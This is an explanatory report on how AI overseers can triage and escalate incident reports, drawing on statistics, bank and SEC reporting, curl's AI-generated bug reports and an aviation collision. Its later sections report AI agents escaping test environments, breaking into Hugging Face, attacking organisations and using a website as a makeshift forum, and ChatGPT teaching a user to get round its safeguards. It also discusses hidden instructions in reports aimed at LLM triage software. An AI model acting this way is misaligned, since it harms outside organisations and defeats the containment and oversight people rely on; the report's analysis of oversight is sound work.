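A weekly test catches sudden jumps well but can miss smaller increases that continue for months. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, catches these smaller increases by adding up each week's excess.

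Suppose a company normally gets 20 reports a week of some harm, its usage is steady, and it wants to know if the average rises to about 26. It works through these steps:

1. Choose a reference value between the normal level and the level that would be worrying. Here it is 23.
2. Each week, subtract 23 from the number of reports and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a run of quiet weeks can't cancel out a later rise.
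4. Investigate if the total goes above a limit, here 15.

new total = max(0, old total + reports this week − 23)

| Week | Reports | Reports minus 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 (new release) | 26 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | +4 | 7 |
| 5 | 22 | −1 | 6 |
| 6 | 28 | +5 | 11 |
| 7 | 25 | +2 | 13 |
| 8 | 27 | +4 | 17 (alarm) |

Six weeks averaging almost 26 reports are hard to explain by luck, although no single week looks alarming. Even 28 or more reports would occur by chance about one week in 20. The chart raises an alarm in the sixth week after the release. With these settings, false alarms should be several years apart. A lower limit would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. If usage grows by a tenth, the company should raise the reference value by a tenth too.

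Researchers have tried these charts on AI systems, though mostly to monitor accuracy rather than reports. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested a chart by suddenly raising the share of cases from groups of patients on whom a cancer-detection model did badly. The chart quickly detected the lasting fall in sensitivity that resulted. Because the researchers created this shift themselves, the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would help in a hospital.

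Few companies seem to plan for this kind of monitoring, at least in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

### How regulators could get part of the way

A regulator could do much of this if companies told it how their usage divides between versions, even if they kept the totals secret. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. They designed it to find groups of people who suffer more harm than others, but the same arithmetic works for model versions:

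relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of use) ÷ over-reporting

Suppose one version of an AI system handles 10% of conversations but accounts for 30% of the reports of a harm. If its users are at most twice as likely as average to report a given harm, the risk per conversation is at least 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times the average. The weak point is that the regulator has to assume the limit on how much more likely these users are to report.

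Dai and colleagues' test also lets an overseer check after every report without the repeated checks adding false alarms. They applied it to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. At the lowest of their three thresholds, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. That would have been between late February and late March 2021. They ran the test years later and already knew to look for myocarditis, so a regulator watching hundreds of possible harms would probably have been slower.

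Open models limit both approaches. Stein and colleagues point out that nobody has complete usage figures for a model with public weights, because anyone can run it on their own hardware. For such models, overseers may need the cruder ratio that drug regulators use.

### Language models as first readers

All these tests require extracting a model name, a date and a type of harm from free text. Language models can do this quickly, and several groups have compared their output with people's.

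*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a system, tried by the AI Incident Database, that makes two separate requests to Anthropic's Claude. The first request summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns categories, and the second rates the severity of each harm. The system also records a short reason for every decision so that people can trace mistakes. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Ratings varied more for harms that depend on interpretation than for harms based on numbers.

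On simpler questions, language models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In tests by Mengesha and colleagues, a small, older Claude model's average kappa with the human coders was 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots, slightly above the coders' averages with each other. The researchers treat this as a sanity check because each topic had only three or four human coders. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code what organisations did to make amends after AI incidents. Compared with human labels for 200 incidents, the model was 87% accurate on the actions and 79% accurate on who was responsible.

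Averages like these can hide categories where the software is nearly useless. Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort their incidents into 20 categories of security risk, and then checked the labels by hand:

| Category | Share of labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 93% |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | 93% |
| Getting round safeguards with images, video or audio | 44% |
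| Undoing safety training through further training | 33%, from a single check |
| Exposure of hidden instructions | 31% |
| Weaknesses in the databases that models search | 13% |

A regulator that counted the last category without checking would count mostly mistakes. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But some of the confusion comes from overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the 20, and the human reviewers also found such cases hard to sort. The 323 spot checks of individual labels covered only technical security reports, not the news stories about discrimination and deepfakes, which are closer to what a member of the public would send.

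### Harder judgements about cause

Software does worse when it has to judge whether a product caused the harm. Ha and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on 337 pairs of drugs and reactions that their experts had also rated. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 80%, depending on the model and the instructions. The experts had rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so the worst setup did slightly worse than a program that always answered "unlikely".

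The best setup did well on clear cases. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for "unlikely" and 0.79 for both "certain" and "probable". It was only 0.29 for "possible", where an overseer most needs help because the evidence is ambiguous. The researchers had chosen reports with complete dates and tidied them into a standard layout, so real reports would probably be harder to classify.

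Running the software several times corrects only some of its errors. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) classified each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes random errors, but the models in Ha and colleagues' study mostly gave the same answer each time, including when it was wrong. Comparing different models is more useful, because an overseer can have a person review the reports that the models classify differently.

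*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and found a similar divide, with language models most reliable at extracting defined facts from text and weakest at open-ended judgements. Studies of drug interactions often found high sensitivity but low specificity, which would overwhelm an office with false alarms. The evidence is also weak, since one reviewer rated the design of 58 of the 83 evaluations as having a high risk of bias and the other rated 63 that way.

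Aviation's many safety reports offer only limited guidance on automated screening. *The record is part of the task* (2026) notes that most tests of software on safety reports use public collections, mainly ASRS. Those reports have had names removed and carry labels from expert analysts, so software that does well on them may do worse on an organisation's own raw records.

### New harms, loaded reports and tired reviewers

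Software that has to choose from a list tends to put new problems into existing categories. The classifier behind Lambros and Wilson's incident ranking never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the 1,200 reports in their hand-labelled set should have received it. Another language model correctly labelled 49% of those reports. Statisticians who know how often software misses a category can correct its count, unless the software never uses that category at all. An AI overseer should test its software on reports that fit nothing on the list, and send any report labelled "other" to an experienced reader.

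The wording of a report can also affect how software classifies it. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong classifications, which is why the severity step receives only a structured list of harms. Those writers weren't trying to mislead anyone, but someone could deliberately hide an instruction in a report to give it top priority. A company that has to report an incident could also describe it so blandly that it gets a low score.

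Mylius's two-step design offers some protection against hidden instructions, because an instruction has to get through the first step to influence the second. But the design can't keep false statements out of the structured list. The software that reads reports also shouldn't be able to delete or close them, so that if someone tricks it, the overseer loses some time but not the report.

A human check is useful only if the reviewer would notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that statements invented by a language model can be coherent and clinically plausible, so non-specialists struggle to spot them. A busy reviewer who sees "low severity" at the top of a file may read the rest looking for confirmation. Lambros and Wilson avoided this when they built their hand-labelled set. Their reviewer labelled each report from its text alone before seeing the models' answers and making a final decision.

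Reviewers can also learn to distrust software too much. Barrett and colleagues cite an evaluation in which human assessors, overwhelmed by false matches, misclassified some real duplicates. To test for the opposite problem, an overseer could hide the software's label on a tenth of the files and compare decisions. If reviewers agree with the software far more often when they can see its label, they are probably relying on it too much.

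### Which steps to automate

The case for automation is strongest where the task is narrow and a mistake is easy to reverse:

| Step | Can software do it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pull out the model, date and type of harm | Yes, with spot checks | Language models are most reliable at this kind of task |
| Assign a category | Only for categories where the office has measured few errors | Accuracy varies enormously between categories |
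| Link possible duplicates | No, it should suggest links | A wrong merge can hide a victim |
| Calculate ratios, rates and running totals | Yes | This is arithmetic, and a person reads whatever it flags |
| Move a report up the queue | Yes, within a daily limit | A mistake costs a few minutes of reading |
| Judge whether the AI caused the harm | No | Software is weakest on ambiguous cases |
| Close a report or move it to the bottom | No | Nobody may ever notice the mistake |

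Software can also recode old reports when the categories change, which Mylius gives as one reason for building the system. People would rarely have time to recode them by hand.

A small office can have staff make every decision to close a report. At five minutes each, 1,000 reports a month would take about 83 hours, or roughly half of one person's time. A company that screens millions of chats has to let software set most of them aside, so it needs people to check a sample of those.

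## How reporting rules change what arrives

The reports an overseer has to triage depend on the rule that defines what people must report and what happens if they don't. Changing that rule can flood an office with reports or leave it with almost none, and it can also change how useful each report is.

### Why banks may report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money. The reports go to a government agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which forwards them to investigators. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report laundering, as AmSouth Bank was ($50 million), but it is not fined for reporting an innocent customer.

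*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank reports possible money laundering to investigators. The bank checks each transaction and gets a rough idea of whether it is suspicious. It can't fit everything it knows into a short form, so in the model investigators learn only whether the bank filed a report. If they later uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank.

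Suppose 1,000 transactions include 10 cases of laundering, and the bank's checks are 90% accurate, like the screen in the first section. (The figures are invented.) The bank finds 108 transactions suspicious, of which 9 are laundering. The other 892 look harmless, but one of them is laundering too. Filing a report costs $100 in staff time, and investigators have a 1% chance of uncovering laundering that nobody reported. The bank will report a harmless-looking transaction if the fine it risks by staying silent outweighs the cost of filing:

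(1 ÷ 892) × 1% × fine > $100

If the fine is above about $8.9 million, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, and investigators learn nothing from the fact that it filed. If they can look into 50 cases, they should expect to find one case of laundering every two months instead of about four a month. In Takáts's model, investigators catch no more laundering when the bank reports everything than when it reports nothing.

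The fine can also be too low. When checking costs $10 per transaction, the bank saves money by not checking at all if the fine is below about $231,000. Any fine between the two limits produces useful reports.

Cheaper filing can close the gap between the two limits. If software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $1, the upper limit falls to about $89,000 and the lower limit only to about $112,000. Any fine that makes the bank check its transactions then also makes it report all of them. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology could have this effect.

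He suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that each bank still has a reason to hold back weak reports. He also argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators would then search harder, which raises the risk of getting caught, so the same fine would put more pressure on the bank.

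### How good the evidence is

FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

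This fits the model but doesn't prove it. The figures cover only a few years, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed much else in American law enforcement. The prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so a report that helped convict a drug trafficker might not show up in them.

Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Italian banks may have been reporting too little beforehand, in which case the model would also predict that more pressure helps.

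Another reply to Takáts is that a weak report can become useful later. An investigator who starts looking into someone in September can search for a report that nobody acted on in March. Takáts's model leaves this out because it treats each report as concerning a single transaction. Similarly, a vague complaint about an AI chatbot may make sense once five others mention the same model version. This possibility is a good reason to store weak reports in searchable form, which takes little effort, but not to have staff study each one when it arrives.

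### When companies report too little

An AI company that files an incident report is usually reporting on itself, whereas a bank reports on its customers. Filing therefore exposes the AI company to lawsuits and bad publicity, as well as taking staff time.

Suppose each report costs an AI company $1 million in this way, and one suspected incident in 12 is real, as with the bank's suspicious transactions. If the regulator has a 1% chance of discovering a real incident without a report, reporting saves the company money only if the fine exceeds $1.2 billion. If that chance is 50%, the fine only has to exceed $24 million. Inspections and protected channels for employees raise the chance of discovery, so they can encourage reporting more than a larger fine would, which agrees with the Italian results.

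Takáts's warning applies better where AI companies report on their users, as OpenAI does when it refers accounts to the police. A company that faces blame for every attacker it misses, but none for referring harmless people, has the same incentives as the bank Takáts describes.

Employees have more to lose from reporting than companies do. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mentions that some of the people who shared a $12 million award had suffered hardships because of their reporting. To offset this risk, aviation relies mainly on limited immunity, while the SEC offers money.

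### What rewards did to SEC tips

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In fiscal year 2025 it awarded over $60 million to 48 people. Paying only for successful cases, and paying more to people who help staff understand them, should favour good information. The SEC also reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long to report.

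The number of tips has risen quickly, but two people sent a large share of them:

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that the apparent growth up to 2024 disappears without the tips from those two people. In 2025 the total rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. An overseer that planned its staffing from the total alone would have overestimated growth up to 2024 and underestimated it in 2025.

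The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. The rule applies only to award claims, so it doesn't stop anyone from sending thousands of tips.

The effect of the rewards on the quality of tips is harder to determine. According to Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that rewards increase the number of tips. But nobody can see which tips would have arrived without the money. Successful cases don't show the effect on quality either, because they take years and some of the whistleblowers would have come forward anyway.

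### How AI flooded curl with reports

Curl, a free program for transferring data, has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. The project used to pay people who found security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more reports, written with AI, of flaws that didn't exist.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several ways to stop them, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

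By April the invented flaws had almost vanished, but there was more work than ever. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the AI flood. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models also improved during those months. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, so better models probably explain most of the change.

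For a stretch in October, about 10 new reports arrived each day. Every report in the previous few months had involved AI, and Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) explains that he can't ignore them because they are usually accurate.

An accurate report can still be unimportant. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

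| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Curl's maintainers, who had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, found a real problem in 91% of the reports but a vulnerability in only 11%. The wrong report suggested a fix that would have created the flaw the report warned about.

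AI-generated reports cost far more to review than to produce. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each took $128,000 worth of labour. Overseers of AI should expect the same imbalance once people use AI agents to test other companies' models and report the findings.

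### When repair can't keep up

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and publishes how many reach each stage. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
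| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is more comparable to the 91% of reports in which curl's team found a real problem than to curl's 11%. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings directly, without the outside check.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries in the ledger as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received another 4,866 flaws. The ledger count may be lower than the count of 629 fixed flaws because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw from the ledger until its disclosure window closes. On either count,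 maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

By May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). The number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500 in less than six months. Part of the increase is just delay, because many of the reports were recent and patches take time.

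Assessing reports is a bottleneck as well as repair. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and more than 31,000 of the possible flaws had not been reviewed by outside firms. At curl, assessing a report takes hours or days, while the fix itself is usually quick. An AI regulator that encourages more reports should therefore check whether developers have enough people to assess and fix what arrives, or it may only move the backlog from its own office to theirs.

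### What each remedy would lose

An overseer can cut its workload by changing the reporting rules, but every change will also keep out some real warnings.

**Severity thresholds** exclude minor events. They work badly if reporters rate their own findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). An AI company that reports on itself has the opposite temptation, to call a serious event minor. The threshold should therefore rest on facts that others can check, such as whether someone needed hospital treatment. Even then, the overseer won't receive reports of near misses or of small harms that add up.

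**Structured forms** make reports quicker to read. Curl's question about whether reporters had used AI failed because nobody could check the answers, but staff can check a model version or steps that reproduce the fault. A form could also include a field for the reporter's confidence, which would give an overseer more information than Takáts's investigators had. Most fields should be optional, because a form that requires too much will lose reports from bereaved relatives who don't know the technical details and from employees whom those details could identify.

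Batch reports suit common, minor events, but only if the sender summarises the events. Anthropic's single email to curl held a separate report for each of the 45 findings. Stenberg had to enter each one in the project's public issue tracker, partly by hand, and he spread the work over several days to spare his team. A quarterly table of minor failures by model version and type of harm would take much less reading. However, a fault that appears in the first week of a quarter could go unnoticed for three months, and readers could miss an unusual case because the table gives only totals.

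Filing fees are reasonable for large companies but risky for the public. A fee would deter people with nothing to gain from a warning before it deterred those hoping for a reward. The time it takes to file is also a weak barrier. According to PolicyRisk, the SEC estimates that an online tip takes half an hour. At that rate, the two people who together sent 12,000 tips in a year would each have needed 3,000 hours, but they were probably much faster. A limit on open reports per person might work better. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes, though people can get round such limits with extra accounts. An overseer with such a limit would need an exception for urgent dangers, or a prolific researcher's most important warning might have to wait behind two trivial ones.

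Reputation scores would favour people whose earlier reports proved right. They could have counted against Markopolos, whose earlier tips to the SEC had a mixed record, and would be useless for an employee who reports one danger in a career. Overseers can avoid most of this problem by letting a good record raise a report's priority but never letting a poor or missing record lower it.

**Separate channels** keep routine reports from delaying urgent ones. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled flaws of low or medium severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. But public handling also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit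 the minor flaws.

An AI regulator could use two lanes without publishing anything, but staff could put a serious report in the routine lane, where nobody gets to it. If the routine lane receives 900 reports a month and 1% of them are urgent, 9 urgent reports will enter it every month. The routine lane therefore needs its own staff and a maximum waiting time, and reporters need a way to object if they think their report is in the wrong lane.

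## Escalating a credible warning to someone who must act

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a charted path called Route 4, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was above Route 4's maximum height of 200 feet, but even a helicopter that kept to that limit could pass just 75 feet below a landing jet.

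The FAA, which regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, had been receiving warnings for years about the airspace where the two aircraft collided. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its conclusions in 2026. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations" in the probable cause.

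### What the records showed

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the board, lists six systems that collected safety reports and four that recorded aircraft positions. Five of the six reporting systems, including NASA's ASRS, contained reports of close calls near the airport. The Army's system contained none.

The best-known figure, reported by FlightGlobal, is that helicopters and commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they came within about 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically.

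Other sources have very different numbers. The rest of the figures below come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman. The testimony reproduces the report's analysis.

| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic risk detection | Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| The 85 serious cases | Within about 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | 2.2 |
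| Radar records, Routes 1 and 4 only | Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Radar records, Routes 1 and 4 only | Within 500 feet | 5.6 |
| Cockpit collision alarms | Instructions to a pilot to climb or descend | About 15 |
| Airline pilots' reports | Close calls with helicopters | 1.5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. A helicopter 400 feet directly below a jet would count as within 500 feet but not as one of the 85 serious cases. The pilots also filed 85 reports, but those are a separate set. Price notes that the first estimates conflicted with later ones and that "close encounter" had no standard definition. Without one, nobody could tell whether the problem was getting worse or whether Washington was more dangerous than other airports.

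### How the warnings came to nothing

The FAA's automatic system, designed to pick out risky events, produced 874 reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025, and staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken the rules. They didn't normally look for pilots' voluntary reports, which might have described the same events.

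A close pass can be legal if the helicopter pilot has told the controller that the jet is in sight. A reviewer who checked only whether each pass was legal could therefore close case after case correctly without noticing that the passes kept happening in the same place.

Other organisations knew even less. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures. The airline whose jet crashed reviewed its alarms, but often months later, and had no access to the FAA's position data.

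The tower's controllers recognized the danger. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the suggestion in later years and recalled getting little explanation of why managers didn't adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for locations on the ground.

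The controllers had correctly diagnosed the problem but couldn't redraw a chart. The managers who could redraw it had access to data that would have supported the controllers, but they did not connect it to the controllers' diagnosis. Unlike in the Madoff case, where SEC staff left a decisive check unfinished, a manager at Washington could have seen from a chart alone that the two paths were too close.

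To those managers, 15,000 close encounters without a collision could have looked like evidence that the arrangement was safe. Controllers described a "make it work" attitude, which succeeded for years. This is a good reason to decide how many close calls are too many before they start to seem normal.

### Six parts of a working rule

The controllers' proposals reached people with the authority to act, but nothing required those people to decide by a certain date or to explain themselves. The Washington record suggests that an escalation rule should contain six things.

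Escalation should start with a trigger that the organisation has set in advance. Suppose the FAA had decided in October 2021 that ten encounters as close as the 85 serious ones would force a review of the route. At 2.2 a month, the tenth would have come in about five months, nearly three years before the collision. I chose ten in hindsight, but almost any fixed number would have forced a review in time. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

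The rule also needs a named owner and a deadline, but the deadline achieves little if the owner needs permission from people who can't meet it. After the crash, government rules called for testing the controllers for alcohol within two hours if possible. But the decision to test depended on a conference call between managers, which the FAA's procedures allowed up to three hours to arrange. The managers decided after almost three and a half hours, when the controllers had gone home, and nobody tested them for alcohol. The NTSB recommended letting a supervisor on the spot decide alone.

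Anyone who declines to act should have to write down why. Until the Washington tower dropped the requirement in 2023, supervisors had to log the time and reason whenever they gave one controller both the helicopters and the airplanes. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were available to split them. The NTSB concluded that dropping the log had made supervisors less likely to think about the risk. A written reason also lets the person who raised the warning respond to it. For example, if the objection to "hotspot" is that the word applies only on the ground, the controllers can suggest another word.

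Staff should have a route around a manager who blocks a warning. Tower controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting system, and they filed 520 reports about the airport in under 13 years. But some staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. The route has to lead to somebody who can reopen the decision, because a second inbox is not enough if the same managers control what happens next.

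Finally, the owner needs authority to impose interim measures before anyone has proved the case. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts on March 14, 2025, ten months before the NTSB determined the probable cause. It could have done the same earlier, based on the near misses. But interim measures have drawbacks. Police and other emergency helicopters used the route, so the NTSB also asked for an alternative. A temporary restriction should have an end date so that someone has to reconsider it.

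An AI regulator could fit all six parts into a short rule:

> If two unconnected testers show that a public model gives usable help with a chemical weapon, the head of enforcement must decide within 24 hours whether to have the company restrict the model. The head of enforcement must send any refusal in writing to the testers and to a commissioner outside the enforcement division, who can overrule it. A restriction lapses after 14 days unless the head of enforcement renews it.

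The regulator would need the legal power to impose the restriction. Without it, the last part of the rule is only a request.

### What should set off an escalation

Three types of trigger suit different kinds of evidence:

| Trigger | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One severe report | An employee says that someone has copied a model's weights | A hoaxer can set it off |
| A cluster | Twelve users in a month say the same version of a companion app encouraged them to stop eating | It needs consistent categories and enough reports |
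| Independent corroboration | A pharmacist and a university researcher who have never met report the same dosing error | The sources may not really be independent |

An office should escalate a severe report, even one that is probably wrong, if waiting would remove the chance to act. The owner must then make a decision, which might be to run a quick check or phone the company. For clusters of reports, an office could escalate when a running total like the one described earlier reaches its alarm limit.

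Corroboration can change the picture very quickly. Suppose staff give a claim a 5% chance of being true after the first report, or odds of 1 to 19. They judge that a second report from an unconnected source is ten times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. (The numbers are invented.) The odds then become:

- after a second independent report, 10 to 19, or about 34%
- after a third, 100 to 19, or about 84%

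If the second and third people only read about the problem on the first person's blog, the chance stays close to 5%. Staff should ask each person how they learned of the problem before counting their reports as corroboration.

### The account OpenAI did not refer

According to police, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI had banned later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI already had a policy on when to alert police, and employees had wanted to alert them about this user. The company did not do so because it decided that the user's conversations about gun violence fell short of the "credible and imminent planning" that its policy then required.

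Plaintiffs in several lawsuits dispute that this was just a judgement about the evidence. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 21. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Plaintiffs in earlier suits, described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies their claims, and the allegations remain unproven.

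If the allegations are true, a looser threshold would not have been enough, because the people making the decision were also responsible for the company's reputation and staff who disagreed could not bypass them. A company could give the decision to a safety officer whom the public affairs team can't overrule, and let any reviewer who disagrees ask someone else for a second decision.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and says it would refer the same account today. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised. The province also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

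The ban was a kind of interim measure, but it dealt with OpenAI's product rather than the danger to other people. The conversations may also have needed escalating to the people who build the model. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. Engineers would have to fix that fault while police assessed the threat, so one conversation may need a separate owner for each task.

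### From escaped agents to the European Commission

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly, and *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (Pană, 2026) covered it on July 22. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

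OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required the report but may not require one for future incidents. California officials said the event did not meet their state's threshold.

The AI Office got no formal report about two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. In the other, according to independent researchers, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

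Accounts of the website incident conflict. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote on September 8 that OpenAI had filed a report about it. Euractiv's later account is more reliable because the outlet had been following the company's filings and checked with the Commission. Hennis also noted that the Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met its deadline.

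In mid-September, OpenAI published further cases of models behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had sent them requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

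As of early December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open one in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The news of the requests came 12 weeks after the Hugging Face story. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2, which explains part of the delay. Euractiv also notes that the law doesn't specify exactly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. It was outside researchers who exposed the RubyGems incident.

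The AI Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during an internal test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. This dispute also makes it unclear what interim measure the AI Office could impose. If the danger came from a test, recalling a product would not help, and it would be more useful to stop similar tests until the company has fixed its containment.

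### When several countries need to know

The Hugging Face break-in involved an American company's models, and its possible effects on European organisations were one of the things the Commission asked about. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs attention from more than one country. The assessor works through them in order:

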